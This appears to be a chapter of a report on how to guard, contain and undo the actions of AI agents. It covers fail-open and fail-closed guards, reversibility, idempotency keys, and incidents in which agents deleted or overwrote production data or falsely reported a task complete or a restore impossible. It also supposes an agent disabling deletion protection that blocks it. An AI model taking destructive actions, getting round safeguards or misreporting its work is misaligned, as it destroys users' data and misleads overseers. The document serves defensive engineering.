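| Quirks of the operating environment | 1 | Shell scripts that worked on the development machine behaved differently on the production Mac. |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days. |
| Lost or diluted errors | 5 | A summary counted checks that failed but not checks that crashed, and reported that every rule held. |
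| Fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into a news analysis. |
| Missed steps and blind spots in diagnosis | 8 | Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days. |

The fabrication began with a malformed character in some scraped text, which broke a request to a language model. The server returned an error, and a logging function wrote it to the stream that the next step read as data. A model meant to find themes in the user's notes received error messages instead. It wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models), and the system sent this to the user as a routine digest. Wu calls this pattern "fail-plausible", because the user receives a convincing false report instead of an error or silence. The most important repair was to send log messages to a separate stream.

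For months, 67 governance checks ran no code because the program looked for their code under one name in a configuration file that stored it under another. Running nothing produces no error, so all 67 passed. Someone discovered the fault after deliberately breaking a rule to test a new check and seeing the check pass. In another case, an automated edit put the same mistake into eight scripts. A fail-open guard caught the resulting errors and skipped the new validation in all eight.

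The backups failed because the operating system was denying them access. It was denying the diagnostic tools access too, but they returned empty results, which the diagnosis recorded as normal.

People discovered about 70 percent of the failures by noticing something odd in the system's output. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and concluded that the existing governance checks could have prevented none of them, while checks added afterward would at least partly block a repeat of 13. These figures need care because the study included only incidents that the automated indicators had missed, so a check that worked would have kept an incident out. Wu acknowledges this for the unit tests, but it also largely explains why the review found no incidents that the governance checks could have prevented.

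The study covers one system with one operator, who may read its output more closely than most people would. Wu and Claude classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and Claude drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The percentages therefore can't predict what other companies would find. The individual cases are stronger evidence, because Wu has published the code and a full account of each incident.

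### Should a broken guard stop the action?

People usually notice when a fail-closed guard breaks, because the agent's work stops. A fail-open guard needs a separate alarm, and alarms can break too. When a central part of Wu's system was down for nine hours, three independent alarms failed. One of them went through a filter for quiet hours that also suppressed emergency messages.

A guard that fails closed can stop a lot of legitimate work. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that blocks any call whose effect it can't determine, including general shell commands. One refusal can also cause many later failures. In the paper's medical tests, the guard's policy didn't allow the agent to register a patient, so most of the later calls failed because the patient didn't exist.

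A rough comparison of costs can help with the choice. Let h be the probability that an action is harmful, H the cost of that harm, and B the cost of blocking a legitimate action. Failing closed is better when:

h × H > (1 − h) × B

If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and blocking a legitimate one costs $20 in lost time, failing closed is worthwhile when the harm would cost more than about $200,000. Deleting a production database with no usable backup could easily cost that much. A guard can reasonably fail open when the action is deleting a file that the agent can restore in a minute. The probability h that an action is harmful may also be higher than usual while the guard is broken, because the same outage can give the agent false or missing information. If so, failing closed is worthwhile even for somewhat less costly harms.

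Blocking an action can sometimes cause irreversible harm. If an agent is trying to stop a program that is overwriting customer records, a guard that fails closed, blocking actions when it breaks, lets the damage continue. Companies can therefore choose how the guard fails for each kind of action, so that when it breaks, the agent can still read files and stop its own jobs but has to wait before deleting anything. People may also switch off a guard that blocks too much. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off.

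Failing closed also works only if the guard can detect its own failure. Wu's 67 empty checks ran without an error, and so would a gate that read an empty protected list. Blocking actions after an error would not have helped in either case, but a scheduled test to confirm that the guard refuses a forbidden action would have exposed both failures.

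## Can a harmful or interrupted action be contained and undone?

If every guard misses a harmful action, the damage depends on how much the action can change and whether someone can undo it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends planning how to recover from each kind of action before deployment, when recovery is easiest to design.

The simplest protection limits how much one action can affect. An agent that has to update 10,000 prices can change 10, wait for a check, and then continue, so a mistake in the first batch leaves only 10 wrong prices. A harness could also list what a command would delete and pause if the list has more than five items. That would have stopped the "terraform destroy" command that removed a whole platform at DataTalks.Club, but not the single request that deleted a single volume at PocketOS. When one item holds everything valuable, a company needs to give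 the agent a credential that can't reach that item, or have a way to restore it.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by how far their effects can be repaired and traces the idea to the saga, a database design from 1987. A saga splits a long job into steps and pairs them with compensating steps, which counteract the originals if the job fails.

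| Kind of action | Example | Repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing a private file | Put back the saved version | Nothing, if nobody has used the changed file |
| Compensable | Charging a customer twice | Refund one payment | Fees, and some days without the money |
| Irreversible | Emailing customer records to a stranger | None | The stranger has the records |

The same command can belong in different rows. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent restoring it already has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Time matters too. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) counts a trade within its cancellation window as partially reversible, but a released wire transfer as irreversible.

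Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools that agents can use through MCP servers. By their labels, 203 of the tools change something, but only 31 of these make changes that can be undone exactly, while 115 make irreversible ones. The labels are drafts and may be too optimistic. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help and agreed with only 75, rating 67 of the actions as harder to undo than labeled and 6 as easier.

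Undoing an action can destroy later work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and then someone changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased that person's work in all four test files. A merge that compared the saved, agent-edited and current versions removed only the agent's change. When both had edited the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

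Some systems build the undo into each tool. In *CoAgent* (2026), a tool that deletes a database saves its tables and rows first and comes with a script that can restore them. No script can reverse an external email or a payment, so the system holds these back until the agents ahead in line have finished and their work won't need revising.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs tool calls and, after a failure, runs a matching compensation for each one. If it can't find a compensation, it treats the tool as having no side effects. An email tool could therefore be treated as harmless because a sent email can't be undone. It is safer to treat unknown actions as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi do by default.

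### What Grigorev changed

After AWS's restoration of his database, Grigorev kept the protections he had begun adding while he waited. They would have acted at different points in the accident:

| Protection | What it would have changed |
|---|---|
| Terraform's state file in shared online storage | The first "plan" would have recognized the running platform, so the agent would have had no duplicates to create or clean up. |
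| A person reviews every plan and runs every destructive command | The deletion would have waited until Grigorev had read what it would remove. |
| Deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS | The command to delete the database would have failed. |
| Backups outside Terraform's control, with older versions kept | The database would have gone, but he would still have had backups. |
| A nightly restore test | A recently tested copy of the database would have been ready to use. |

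Moving the state file removes the original trigger, but it also gives Terraform constant access to the production file. If one file still covers both projects, a later "destroy" meant for the new site would delete the course platform even if no one unpacked an archive. Grigorev says he is considering a separate AWS account for the new project, which would address this.

He also notes that deletion protection can be explicitly disabled. An agent that treats the error from a blocked deletion as an obstacle might disable it, unless its credential lacks permission to change the setting. Having a person run the command is also a limited safeguard. Grigorev had agreed to the deletion, so running the command himself would have helped only if it had led him to read the list of resources.

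About an hour after AWS makes its regular 2 a.m. backup, a small program starts the restore test by creating a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another program counts the rows in one table to confirm that the database works, then stops the database to limit charges to storage. The previous night's copy is then deleted.

The accident happened at about 11 p.m., so the copy would have been about 21 hours old. Grigorev would have lost that day's submissions, but he could have had the platform running again long before AWS finished. The copy is much less useful against silent damage. If an agent corrupts the data at noon and nobody notices before the next night's test, a damaged copy replaces the good one. Counting the rows in one table also can't reveal a problem in another. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for its customers, recommends comparing the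 counts for every table with production, and recording how long the restore took and how old the data was.

### Delayed deletion at Railway

Railway's 48-hour deletion delay covered only deletions made through its website, and at least one customer lost data because of this before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the programming interface on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS accident. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, announced the same delay for deletions through the website and the programming interface.

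*How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier article by Abdelwahab, explains the mechanism. The software marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead, emails the administrators and waits. If someone cancels, it removes the mark and restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data. In the code he published, the software deletes the volume at once if the request doesn't ask for a delay or lacks certain details, such as who made it. Delaying by default would be safer, because if someone forgot the setting, the software would keep the volume for two more days instead of deleting it immediately.

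Recovery still depends on someone noticing the deletion in time. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday, and a volume deleted on a Friday evening is gone by Sunday evening, before many companies return to work. Staged changes avoid this deadline because they take effect only after a person has reviewed and approved the list. But staging covers only changes made through routes that use it, and the PocketOS agent called the programming interface directly.

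Delayed deletion also doesn't protect against overwriting. In July 2026, denseflux reported in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* that Railway's agent had connected a new program to the production database instead of a new database, and that the program overwrote the data. Because nothing had been deleted, there was no pending deletion to cancel. The customer's plan didn't include backups, and Railway declined to restore the data.

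The delay before deletion can also confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon tried five ways to delete a volume because it stayed visible after each report of success, though it was already waiting for deletion. An agent could make the same mistake and might look for a more drastic method. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, another customer could not start a new service because a volume awaiting deletion still counted toward a storage limit.

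Railway now delays the deletion of backups too, according to Abdelwahab. Its guide still includes a warning that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and that only copies stored elsewhere survive the deletion of a project. In the guide's example, those copies go in a storage bucket inside the same project. In document8n's thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, a Railway employee had warned that such a bucket is not a real backup if something takes down the whole project. It is safer to keep a copy in another account, under a credential the agent can't reach.

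For overwritten data, the guide describes point-in-time recovery. The database continuously archives its changes, so an engineer can recreate it as it was at any moment in roughly the past four weeks. The recreated database appears next to the current one, so the engineer can restore the damaged rows from it and keep the orders that have arrived since.

### When nobody knows whether the action happened

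All these methods assume someone knows what the agent did. Suppose an agent tries to add "refund approved" to a support ticket but gets no reply. The ticket may end up with two approvals if the agent sends the update again, or none if it assumes the first attempt worked.

Engineers combine three mechanisms to deal with this. An idempotency key is a label that stays the same whenever the program repeats a request. The service remembers the key and returns the first result if it sees the key again, without repeating the action. An action ledger is a lasting record of what the harness has started and finished. Reconciliation means checking with the target system after an interruption. For the ticket, they work together like this:

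1. The harness writes the update and its key in the ledger and marks the entry as unfinished.
2. It sends the update with the key.
3. The ticket service adds the approval and stores the key, but the harness crashes before the reply arrives.
4. On restarting, the harness finds the unfinished entry and asks the service whether it has carried out a request with that key.
5. If it has, the harness marks the entry as finished. If it hasn't, the harness sends the update again with the same key. If the service can't tell, the entry stays open for a person.

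*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* computes the key from the agent, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. If the blocks last an hour, a request sent at 1:59 and repeated at 2:01 gets two different keys, so the service may carry it out twice. Two intentional $50 payments to the same person in the same block would get the same key, so the second would never happen. Giving each intended action its own number in the ledger avoids both problems.

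Services also discard keys after a time. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) keeps them for 24 hours by default, so a job that stops on Friday and resumes on Monday could repeat an action even with the right key.

### What Xu's fault tests found

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested these mechanisms separately. The study recorded 96 language model responses in 24 constructed cases, then replayed them through different versions of a harness while causing crashes, lost replies and other faults. It ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. A separate record in the target system showed what had happened.

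In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, the full design never repeated an effect, while each of three simpler designs did so 117 times. Without reconciliation, the harness still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that came after the effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened. Without the ledger and its related functions, it also produced no duplicates, but it had no finished record for any of the 170 actions that had taken effect. That version recovered in 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full design.

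A later set of tests with lost or delayed replies helps explain why the simpler designs did not always cause duplicates. Those designs repeated every alert and ticket update, but never a change of case status. The tool accepted a status change only if the case still had its previous status, and this check prevented duplicates as an idempotency key would have. The repeated ticket updates may also have been harmless, since writing the same value twice has the same result as writing it once.

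The full design handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest version, a fail-open baseline that let actions through without valid authorization. On Windows, the median action took about 0.09 seconds longer, which hardly matters if a model needs several seconds to choose each action. The 95th percentile rose by 1.3 seconds, which could matter in a busy system. The full design also did not mark an action as finished without saved evidence, so when Xu forced evidence writes to fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

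Each test ran on a single machine, against a target that Xu built to honor the keys. The Windows and Linux trials used the same 24 cases, so their agreement shows that the program behaves consistently but doesn't show that the result holds for other systems. Within these cases, the differences are still too large to be chance, and they follow from how the mechanisms work. The exact rates at a company would depend on its tools and faults.

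### Can a careful agent manage without keys?

An agent could check whether its first attempt worked before trying again. Li (2026) tested this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, using nine models and six simulated services in 25,930 runs. When an action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, six leading models repeated the action in 0.5 percent of runs, because they nearly always checked first.

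Checking failed when the original request was still in transit. The agent found no sign of the request and sent it again, and then both took effect. The six models caused duplicates in 56 percent of these runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the rate was 74 percent, because no error prompted the models to check.

Li proves that checking cannot solve the first problem unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. A request that never arrived looks the same as one still in a queue until the queued request takes effect. An agent that always finishes the job when a request is lost must eventually send it again, and if the delay is long enough, it will also resend a request that is still queued.

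Waiting works if the delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got 99 percent of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour got only 84 percent right and made the average run last 50 minutes. Offering keys on every action that needed them cut duplicates from 28 to 4 percent in tests with four of the models. Most of the duplicates that remained after late requests came from agents that sent the first request without a key. In two cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry.

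In some cases, being able to check made duplicates more common. The leading models duplicated about 30 percent of the actions they could look up but not label with a key, but only 13 percent of those they had no way to look up, because they usually asked a person instead. Automatic retries by the harness also lowered the share of correct runs from 72 to 50 percent. In 90 percent of the runs with duplicates, the agent reported that the task was complete, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to arrange a refund.

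### Who should repair the damage?

An agent that has misunderstood the system is a poor choice to repair it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a case in which Google's Gemini CLI tried to create a folder, did not notice that the command had failed, and moved a user's files into the missing folder one by one, which destroyed them. When asked to reverse this, it searched for files in a place that had never existed. In the Replit case, the agent told the user that restoring the database was impossible, but he tried anyway and got his data back.

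A person or a separate program should therefore carry out the restoration, using logs and backups that the agent can't change. The person needs to know which effects the restoration can't reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a screen that lists the steps the restoration would reverse and marks the effects it can't.

### Costs, and what stays undone

Storage is often the smallest cost. At Railway's price of $0.015 per gigabyte per month, thirty copies of a 100-gigabyte database cost about $45 a month. Grigorev's bill rose by about 10 percent, but the increase paid for faster AWS support, not backups. Restore tests and reviews of staged changes take people's time, and each extra copy of customer data is another place it can leak from.

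Restoring a backup can't undo a leak. If an agent exposes a password, the company can change it to stop further use, but this doesn't recover anything a stranger has already copied. A customer's leaked medical history can't be replaced the way a password can. If an agent sends a message to the wrong people, those who have read it will still know what it said after it is deleted from the server.

Irreversible actions need protection before they take effect. Holding outgoing mail for ten minutes gives someone time to cancel a message, but it also slows replies. An agent can also do the irreversible step last, after it has confirmed the others. In the earlier hotel example, that step is the email to the guest.
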